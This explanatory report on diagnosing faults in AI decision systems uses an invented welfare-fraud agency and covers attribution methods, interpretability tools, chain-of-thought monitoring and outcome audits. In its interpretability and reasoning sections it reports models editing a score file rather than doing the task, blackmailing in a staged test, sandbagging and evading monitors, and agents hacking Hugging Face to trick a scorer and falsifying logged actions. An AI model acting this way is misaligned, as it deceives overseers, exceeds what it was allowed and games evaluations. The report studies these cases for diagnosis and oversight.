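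Attribution methods also need to define what it means for a feature to be absent, because a model that expects 20 inputs can't run on two. SHAP fills in the missing inputs with values from other files, usually the training data, so the attribution depends on whom the claimant is compared with. Cash wages may get a large share of the score if the comparison files belong to office workers, and almost none if they belong to people who are also paid in cash.

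### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem in the case of A and B is general. Its results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on the comparison files. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from a comparison case to the actual one.

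Suppose an analyst uses only a feature attribution to predict whether a claimant's score would rise or fall if the claimant's income went up slightly. The analyst's method has some guaranteed chance of being right about models where the score rises, and some guaranteed chance of being right about models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the models are flexible enough, as most neural networks are, these two chances cannot add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin reaches the same limit without using the model, with a chance of 0.5 for each.

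An invented example shows how this happens. A score depends only on monthly income, every comparison file has an income of 3,000, and the claimant's income is 1,000. By completeness, the attribution to her income is her score minus the score at 3,000. If those scores are 0.40 and 0.10, the attribution is 0.30. This holds whether her score would rise or fall at an income of 1,100, because the calculation does not use the score at 1,100. If the score at 3,000 were also 0.40, the attribution would be zero even if a small rise in income would get her flagged.

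The proof uses a similar construction for models with many features. It keeps the model's behaviour near the claimant fixed and changes the model far away to give the attribution any chosen value. The proof assumes features with many possible values, such as income, so the theorem does not cover the example with yes-or-no features A and B, though the example illustrates the same problem.

The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, including contrived ones that training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained neural networks, ten of similar accuracy for each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment.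 Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case sometimes did much better on tables, but on images they also came close to guessing.

The networks for tabular data were small, and the image tests were about single pixels, which few people would want to know about. The agency's risk score also comes from a random forest, not a neural network. But the income example relies only on completeness, so it applies to a forest too.

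The theorems do not rule out every use of attribution methods. If the model is linear, most of these methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes at that point, gives the right answer. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for one kind of sensitivity, with no false alarms and over 90% of real cases caught. A computer can do that quickly for a risk score, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so checking every pixel in an x-ray would not be feasible.

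Another response is to attribute the output to groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts (2023)* proves that attributions to single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to groups can succeed. In the earlier example, a separate entry for "A and B together" would distinguish the two models. It would be 0.40 for Model 1, because the pair raises the score by 0.55 and the separate effects account for only 0.15, and zero for Model 2. However, choosing among so many possible groups is difficult.

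### When the methods disagree

A developer who distrusts one attribution method may try another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature raised or lowered the output. One recalled a loan denial in which one method counted a bankruptcy in favour of the denial and another counted it against the denial.

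Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, from which models were trained to predict the COMPAS risk label. When the methods were applied to a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time.

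For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces they scored. When SHAP and another popular method, LIME, divided credit among whole regions of a picture, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.001 between two methods that scored individual pixels.

Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, since they may measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a Shapley value describes the effect of replacing the claimant's values with other people's. Methods may also agree because they share a weakness, so agreement does not prove them right. A developer who sees two rankings has to know what each one measures, but Krishna and colleagues found that people often choose between them on other grounds. In a follow-up study, 14 participants said that they met such disagreements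 at work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed to measure which explanation matched the model better. The often-quoted figure of 86% who had no principled method refers to 12 of these 14 people.

When the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons for preferring one were that it fitted the participant's intuition. Choosing explanations this way makes it harder to find a model's faults. A faithful explanation of the pneumonia network would have listed asthma as *lowering* the risk. That would have seemed absurd to a doctor, who might have preferred an explanation that left asthma out.

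### Attributions as prompts for better tests

Defenders of attributions can accept all of this and reply that nobody should treat an attribution as a diagnosis. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem (2023)*, for instance, treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. On this view, an attribution is a sanity check that suggests where to look for a fault, and a separate test determines whether there is one.

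In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which are attributions for images that highlight the most important pixels. The maps often highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative x-ray and ran the network again. The swap multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only about four raised the negative image's odds as much.

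DeGrave and colleagues describe their attribution method, a version of Integrated Gradients, as guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. That guarantee can support few conclusions, because the method is complete and linear and the impossibility theorems therefore apply to it. The conclusion about the markers still holds because it depends on the swap. The maps helped in choosing what to swap from a practically unlimited number of possible changes to an x-ray.

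The sanity-check reply holds when someone can change the highlighted feature, run the model again and compare the result with a control. It also helps if a person can recognise what the attribution highlights. A radiologist knows at once that a side marker is not a symptom, but she might not know how to interpret a highlighted patch of lung. Attributions to whole regions are probably safer than those to single pixels, since people can recognise regions and different methods seem to give similar results for them more often.

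The reply fails when someone uses an attribution to clear a model. A feature with zero attribution may still change the decision, as in the income example, so a list with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The reply also fails when the explanation goes straight to a person who cannot run the model. A flagged claimant who receives the values 0.25 and 0.30 cannot find out whether Model 1 or Model 2 flagged her.

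Leonelli (2026) is more critical in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, arguing that post hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the process that produced the output, that they can change drastically when the input barely changes, and that they cannot show whether the reasoning was defensible. The first claim is too strong for Shapley values, which are an exact function of the model's outputs when computed without sampling. The third seems right, since even a perfect attribution for the asthma pattern would not have shown that the pattern was a fault. Recognising the fault required knowing how hospitals treated asthmatic patients.

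Attributions also need more testing when more is at stake. Sullivan argues that when a mistake would do more harm, people need stronger evidence both that an extracted dependence is faithful to the model and that it holds in the world. The agency might accept a quick check before it reorders a queue, but it should require much more testing before it stops payments.

The case of the seasonal workers shows how much this approach can contribute to a diagnosis. In the invented figures, an investigator examines 200 honest seasonal workers whom the agency flagged. SHAP ranks "gap between jobs" as the top feature for 160 of them. When she sets the gap to zero in those 160 files and runs the score again, 120 drop out of the top 5,000. As a control, she changes another feature of similar size in the same files, and only 15 drop out. The gap therefore affects the score, but she doesn't yet know whether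 the score is at fault. She then reads the 120 claimants' letters and finds that 90 of the claimants had no gap between jobs. The language model had misread the date on which a job ended.

SHAP could not have pointed to the language model, because it divides the risk score among that score's inputs and takes those inputs as given. The gap was real for the other 30 claimants, so the agency has to check its records of past investigations to see whether such gaps predict fraud. To find out who else is affected, the investigator needs a sample of letters about irregular work from people the agency never flagged. The agency can remove most of the fault by adding a box for the end date to its form, without knowing why the language model misreads those letters. Someone would have to examine the model's internals to learn why.

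## What a model's internals and written reasoning reveal

A new box on the agency's form would not fix the misread letters already on file, or a similar fault in how the language model reads wages. To fix those, the agency would need to know why the model misread 90 letters about irregular work. It could ask the firm that trained the model to trace the activity inside the network. It could also read the reasoning that many language models generate before they answer.

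### From features to an intervention

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find a simple algorithm inside a trained network and show which parts carry it out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic.

A single unit in the network usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers could not label units directly. Instead, they trained a replacement model, a second network that imitates most of the first one's calculations. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at a time. A feature here is a pattern inside the model, not a fact about a claimant. The researchers label each feature by reading passages of text that activate it. For example, a feature that responds to mentions of Texas gets the label "Texas".

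For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others and the output. They drop the weak links and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram called an attribution graph. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, describes the full method.

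That graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside the original model. Turning down the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. When they replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" activity taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

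Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold part of the network fixed while they intervene, so certain effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The attribution graph showed a different procedure, with two routes running in parallel:

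1. One route estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding "something near 57" feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds "the sum is near 92".
2. The other route finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one that responds when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9, which leads to "the sum ends in 5".
3. The routes then combine. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

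The second route works like a memorised table of one-digit sums. The researchers identified its features by running 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotting when each feature was active.

The "6 plus 9" feature also turned up in text that contained no sum, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, which fit their account because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

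Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in that same conversation, they found the features from the two parallel routes again, so the explanation was not faithful. They point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums by a separate process. The reply would help a child learn addition, but an engineer who relied on it to repair a fault in the model's arithmetic would waste time looking for the carrying step.

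### What tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method worked, they needed an hour or two to get the overall picture from a graph. At an hour and a half each, analyzing the agency's 90 letters would take 135 hours and yield a good account of about 22. The number might well be lower, because claimants' letters are longer and messier than a question about Dallas.

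Language models use attention layers to move information from one position in a text to another. The graphs take the pattern of attention as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one position rather than another. In a prompt about the opposite of "small", one crucial interaction worked by changing what the model attended to, and the graph could not show it. This gap is especially awkward for the agency because, if a letter mentions two dates and the model extracts the wrong one, the graph may not show why.

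Lindsey and colleagues say that a search that finds no dangerous reasoning should reduce suspicion only very modestly, because the method could easily have missed it.

### Reading words from the middle of the network

A more recent method from Anthropic gives less detail but is quicker to apply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity at a given layer into a ranked list of words.

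At layer ℓ, the network holds a list of numbers, h_ℓ, for each position in the text. A small change to these numbers alters the numbers in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. The researchers measure this effect and average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives a table of effects, J_ℓ, for each layer. The lens is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

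where *norm* rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's own conversion from final-layer numbers to a score for each word, and *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because on a single prompt, activity may push the model towards a word only because of something peculiar to that prompt.

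Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

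These word-linked patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted the most active ones throughout a text, performance on multi-step problems dropped to almost zero, but the model still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. The document reader's job is to extract facts from passages, so the lens may show little about how it copies a plainly stated date. The lens would probably be more useful when a document gives the date as "the Friday before Easter", which the model has to work out.

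The lens has already been of some use in audits. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" ranked high in the lens as the model entered the false values. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never used blackmail in a staged scenario that invited it, but sometimes did after researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model's good result had therefore depended partly on it representing the scenario as staged. This is another reason to be careful with behavioural tests.

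The words that the lens shows still need interpretation. "Realistic" also ranked high while Opus 4.6 was deciding to edit the file, and Anthropic thinks this probably reflects an intent to make the data plausible. The lens covers only words that the model stores as a single unit of text, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Anthropic has published the code for the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article on a site that hosts open models, reproduces a small example on one of those models. This is a start on independent checking, but most of the evidence concerns Anthropic's own models.

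### Many circuits for one behaviour

Finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour can be computationally very hard. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise nearly the opposite problem, that a search may find many explanations that contradict one another. They ask whether explanations are identifiable, a term from statistics that here means only one explanation passes the tests.

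Researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute it are "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit's units could be interpreted as logical steps in 535.8 consistent ways.

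They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units whose activity matched the algorithms' steps. A match counted only if changing the units altered the output just as changing the step would. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the researchers found 159 matches in total.

The problem got worse when Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, with the median number of circuit interpretations rising from 38 to 910,000. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may differ, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears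 at a larger scale.

Some of this variety may exist in the model itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well as the route through "Texas", so an account that names only one route is incomplete but not false. Contradictory interpretations of the same units are harder to reconcile.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. An invented example shows what this could mean for a repair. The firm has two accounts of the misread letters, which locate the fault in different parts of the network, and each suggests an edit to the model. It tries both edits on the 90 misread letters and on 1,000 letters that the model had read correctly:

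| | Misread letters corrected | Correct letters spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| First edit | 70 of 90 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Second edit | 65 of 90 | 2 of 1,000 |

The agency should choose the second edit. With 100,000 letters a year, the first could introduce almost 4,000 new errors, and the second about 200. Nobody has to decide which account is true, because the accounts were used only to choose which edits to try, and the edits were then tested on letters.

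The reply is much weaker when someone wants to prove that a model does *not* do something. Suppose two accounts of how the model reads dates pass the same tests, but only one of them involves the claimant's surname. The firm cannot cite the account without the surname as proof that surnames make no difference. It would have to change the surnames and run the letters again.

### Reasoning that the model writes down

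A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. It is far easier to read than an attribution graph, and because later words depend on earlier ones, it can contribute to the answer. (The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it could not have done so.)

A model's written reasoning may misrepresent what happens inside the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it often does. In one case they traced, the prompt suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it, making up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. The written reasoning looked like a calculation that happened to arrive at the suggested result.

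Researchers can test for this without looking inside the network. They add something to the input that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the agency suspects that the language model sometimes mistakes the date on a letter's "received" stamp for the date a job ended. In a hypothetical test, it runs the model on 200 letters with and without the stamp, and in 80 of them the stamp changes the extracted date to the stamped one. The model's reasoning mentions the stamp in 20 of those 80, so someone who relied on the reasoning would miss the influence in the other 60. The test only detects influences that somebody thought to add or remove, and it cannot show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

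AI companies also check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour, usually by having a second model read it. Monitorability is how well this works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, states that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning, and incriminating information appears there less often. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

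OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour if the monitor behind the flags relied partly on written reasoning.

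The decline may continue. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work without writing anything down. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning.

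### Inferring motives from transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. These included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another.

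METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The investigators based this conclusion on the reasons that agents gave in their chains of thought. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary that the most common reason was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it. Some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to their own tasks.

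The agents' behavior was consistent with this. Many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so answers would have been of little use to them. One agent that had assigned work to many others seemed to lose interest in the attack when its helpers found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

Agents falsified some of the actions recorded in about 7% of the transcripts, though every example the investigators saw was small. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would not read it. Their reasoning is therefore somewhat better evidence of motive than that of a model trying to evade a monitor.

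The investigators had more serious doubts about their own analysis. There was too much text to read, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. According to Redwood Research's copy of the report, this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. The investigators checked what they could but could not rule out undetected errors or even deliberate deception. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

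They also could not run the main model involved, so they could not, for example, test whether it still joined an attack when given only solvable tasks. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR treats that as a separate subject, which would cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

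### How far each source gets towards a diagnosis

The two sources help with different demands on a diagnosis:

| Demand | Internal activity | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fault? | Weak: a strange mechanism may give correct answers | Useful when the text admits to a violation; silence proves little |
| Where is it? | Strong when tracing works, but several accounts may pass the tests | Weak: suggests places to look, sometimes the wrong ones |
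| Which other cases? | Partial: a feature found in one case may turn up in others | Partial: easy to search in bulk, but misses cases that leave no trace in the text |
| What would remove it? | Good for suggesting an edit, which then needs testing on other cases | Weak: someone has to change the input or the model and run it again |

Both sources are weak on the first demand because a fault is a departure from a standard, and the standard usually comes from outside the model. The two routes to 95 look odd, but they aren't a fault because they give the right answer. The agency knew that 90 dates were wrong because an investigator had read the letters.

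The agency should probably start with the sources that take the least work. It could search the model's written reasoning on thousands of letters for cases where it goes back and forth between two dates, then reword a few hundred of those letters and run them again to see which changes alter the answer. Tracing could wait for the cases that remained unexplained. The agency would need the outside firm for tracing, since attribution graphs require access to the model's internals and the agency sees only its output.

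## Outcome monitoring without access to the mechanism

An agency that cannot inspect an outside firm's language model can still count the model's mistakes. In outcome monitoring, an operator records what happens after a system's decisions and judges the system by that record. This works for a commercial product the operator cannot inspect as well as for a model the operator built.

Written rules need monitoring too. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses benefits to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six consecutive months. Anybody can read the rule, but it may discriminate against women on maternity leave, and officials might not notice until they looked at a list of refusals.

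### The procedure at the invented agency

Suppose the agency monitors its risk score for a year:

1. It chooses the outcomes that matter, which here are honest people flagged and frauds missed.
2. It obtains true labels, meaning reliable verdicts on which claims were fraudulent. An investigator settles every flagged claim, including those that a caseworker would have waved through.
3. It sets limits before anyone sees the results, because people can explain away almost any figure afterwards. The agency will tolerate flagging 4% of honest claimants, and no group's rate may be more than one and a half times another's.
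4. It compares groups.
5. It repeats the count at intervals to catch changes.
6. It ties a breach to a consequence, such as suspending the score.

The year's results are as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,960 | 1,540 |
| Share of honest claimants flagged | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Frauds flagged | 1,200 | 300 |
| Share of flags that were right | 38% | 16% |

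The overall rate of 3.6% is within the first limit, but group B's rate is about three times group A's, which breaks the second. Chance is not a plausible explanation. If both groups had the same rate, about 700 honest people in group B would have received a flag, give or take about 50. Flags in group B are also right less than half as often as flags in group A (last row), which counts against the explanation that fraud is more common in group B and so more of its honest members look suspicious.

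The agency can see all this without looking inside the model, but it can't identify the cause from the table, just as it couldn't from the count of flagged seasonal workers. Monitoring each component separately can narrow the search. For example, the agency might compare the extracted dates with the original letters for 500 claimants in each group and find 10 errors in group A and 45 in group B. At least part of the problem would then arise before the risk score is calculated, though the agency still wouldn't know why the language model made those errors.

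To compare groups, the agency has to know who belongs to which group. If it deliberately kept that information out of the model, it has to hold the information separately for monitoring.

Repeated counts also produce false alarms. In an average month, about 128 honest people in group B receive a flag, and chance alone could move that figure between 107 and 150. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%, and monitoring more groups increases it. The agency could recount after one breach and suspend after a second.

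The agency should also choose in advance a fallback to use if it suspends the score. If it picked 5,000 claims at random, it would catch about 100 frauds a year rather than 1,500, and it would flag about 4,900 honest people, 3,920 in group A and 980 in group B. This would be better for group B than the score, but much worse for group A.

### Fraud that nobody looks for

The agency investigates only flagged claims, so it has no verdicts on the other 95,000. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the score had missed 3,000 frauds instead of 500, the agency's records would look exactly the same. (The rates of wrongly flagged claimants are less affected. Counting every unflagged claim as honest changes them by less than a twentieth of a percentage point.)

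A random audit can estimate how much fraud the score misses. Suppose the agency picks 1,000 unflagged claims by lottery, investigates them and finds 5 frauds. At that rate, the 95,000 unflagged claims would contain 475 missed frauds, so the score seems to catch 1,500 of 1,975 frauds, or 76%. Because this estimate is based on only five frauds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 155 to 1,105 missed frauds, and the score could be catching anywhere from about 58% to 91% of fraud. The audit is also far too small to compare missed fraud between groups.

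A larger audit would give a more precise estimate but involve investigating more honest people. If the agency investigated 10,000 unflagged claims and found 50 frauds, the range would shrink to about 71% to 81%. But it would have investigated 9,950 honest people, nearly three times as many as the score wrongly flags in a year. The agency could save some effort by auditing a larger share of the claims just below the cut-off, as long as every unflagged claim had a known chance of selection.

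The agency also needs a new audit if the developer adjusts the score until it does well on the 1,000 audited claims. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the success rate on a sample is an unbiased estimate of accuracy only if nobody used that sample to choose the model.

### What a clean record allows

Some harms are so rare that a monitor may never see one. Suppose the worst thing the language model could do is attribute one person's letter to another, so that the agency stops the wrong person's benefit. If this happens with probability p, the chance of n letters in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible:

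(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 letters without such an error, the rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 letters a year. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the agency would need 300,000 letters without such an error, which is three years of mail.

The formula assumes independent trials. If the 1,000 letters came from only 40 employers, each with its own standard template, the model might handle all of one employer's letters the same way. The agency would then have closer to 40 trials, and the bound would be 7.5%.

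### Health costs as a proxy for health

A monitor with plenty of labels can still reach the wrong conclusion if the labels record the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial risk score that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used the scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The care program automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

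The score predicted the cost of a patient's care, and it was fair by that standard. Among patients with the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. A monitor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, so an accurate prediction of costs underestimated their needs. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those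 automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The doctors who made many of the enrolment decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The researchers had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective. They point out that outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its mechanism. But the choice of label explained this disparity, and a line in a design document could have revealed that choice. When the researchers trained new models on their own data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model that predicted costs and 26.7% under one that predicted chronic conditions. An operator can therefore sometimes find the cause of a disparity by asking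 what the model learned to predict, even if nobody can follow how it makes the prediction.

The hypothetical agency should ask the same question. If past investigators searched harder for fraud in group B, they would have found a larger share of the fraud there, and a test of the score against their records would share any bias the score had learned from those records.

### A sepsis model tested from outside

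Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, the health-records company Epic Systems released a model to warn hospitals which patients were about to develop sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study was retrospective and covered stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

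The model's AUC was 0.63, where guessing scores 0.5. Wong and colleagues describe this as substantially worse than the performance its developer had reported. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan account of the study, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external tests of the model.

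Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, using scores that the model produced in real time. For each system, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
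|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases. The study therefore recommends that each institution check the model locally. The share of correct alerts depends on how one counts them. If every score above the cut-off counts as an alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, 2% to 4% of alerts were correct.

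The second version did better than the first at all four sites, although it is harder to interpret. The first was a logistic regression, which an expert with access could have inspected, and the second combines many decision trees. The comparison somewhat favours the second version because Epic tuned it to each site's past patients, whereas *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first as having fixed coefficients. Still, the more interpretable first version had performed poorly in hospitals for years, and people discovered this by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes.

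On Epic's advice, the new study left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the early scores were unstable. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

The labels also depend partly on doctors. A patient counted as having a suspected infection only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the study would have missed sepsis that nobody suspected. The alerts were live, so they could have changed the outcomes. An alert might prompt a doctor to order the culture that later makes the case count as sepsis, or to start treatment that prevents organ damage and makes a correct alert look false. Grote and colleagues call such effects performativity. It is reassuring that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new model was introduced, but the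 first effect adds recorded cases and the second removes them, so they could partly cancel out.

### Late harms and staged tests

Monitoring also depends on when a harm becomes visible. If a software change in March makes the agency flag more honest people, it may learn which flags were wrong only when investigations finish nine months later. At the usual rate, it would wrongly flag about 2,600 people in that time, and more if the fault were serious. The agency could watch an earlier sign, such as the share of flags that caseworkers reject in the first week, but this is another proxy, and the agency would have to check periodically that it still predicts the final result. Some harms, such as an eviction after a stopped payment, may never enter the agency's records.

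A further problem is that language models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done in the staged blackmail scenario. A random forest cannot do this because it receives the same numbers in a test as in use.

The agency should check the document reader on a random sample of live mail. If the document reader gets 99% of test letters right but only 95% of live ones, the test letters may be easier. To find out, the agency could put copies of the live letters through the test procedure. If the document reader is more accurate on the same letters there, something about the test procedure is improving its accuracy.

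### Error profiles as a trigger for disclosure

An operator that checks its own system might prefer not to publish the results, particularly if better decisions would cost money. Cofone and Strandburg propose using the pattern of errors to decide when an operator must reveal more about its system.

Their error profile lists the number or rate of each kind of mistake, overall and by group. They call a decision positive if it benefits the person it is about, so a flagged honest claimant is a "false negative" and an undetected fraudster is a "false positive", the reverse of the usual terms in fraud detection. They argue that publishing these figures would not help anyone cheat the system or copy a trade secret, so publication can be mandatory for any system in which society has a significant interest.

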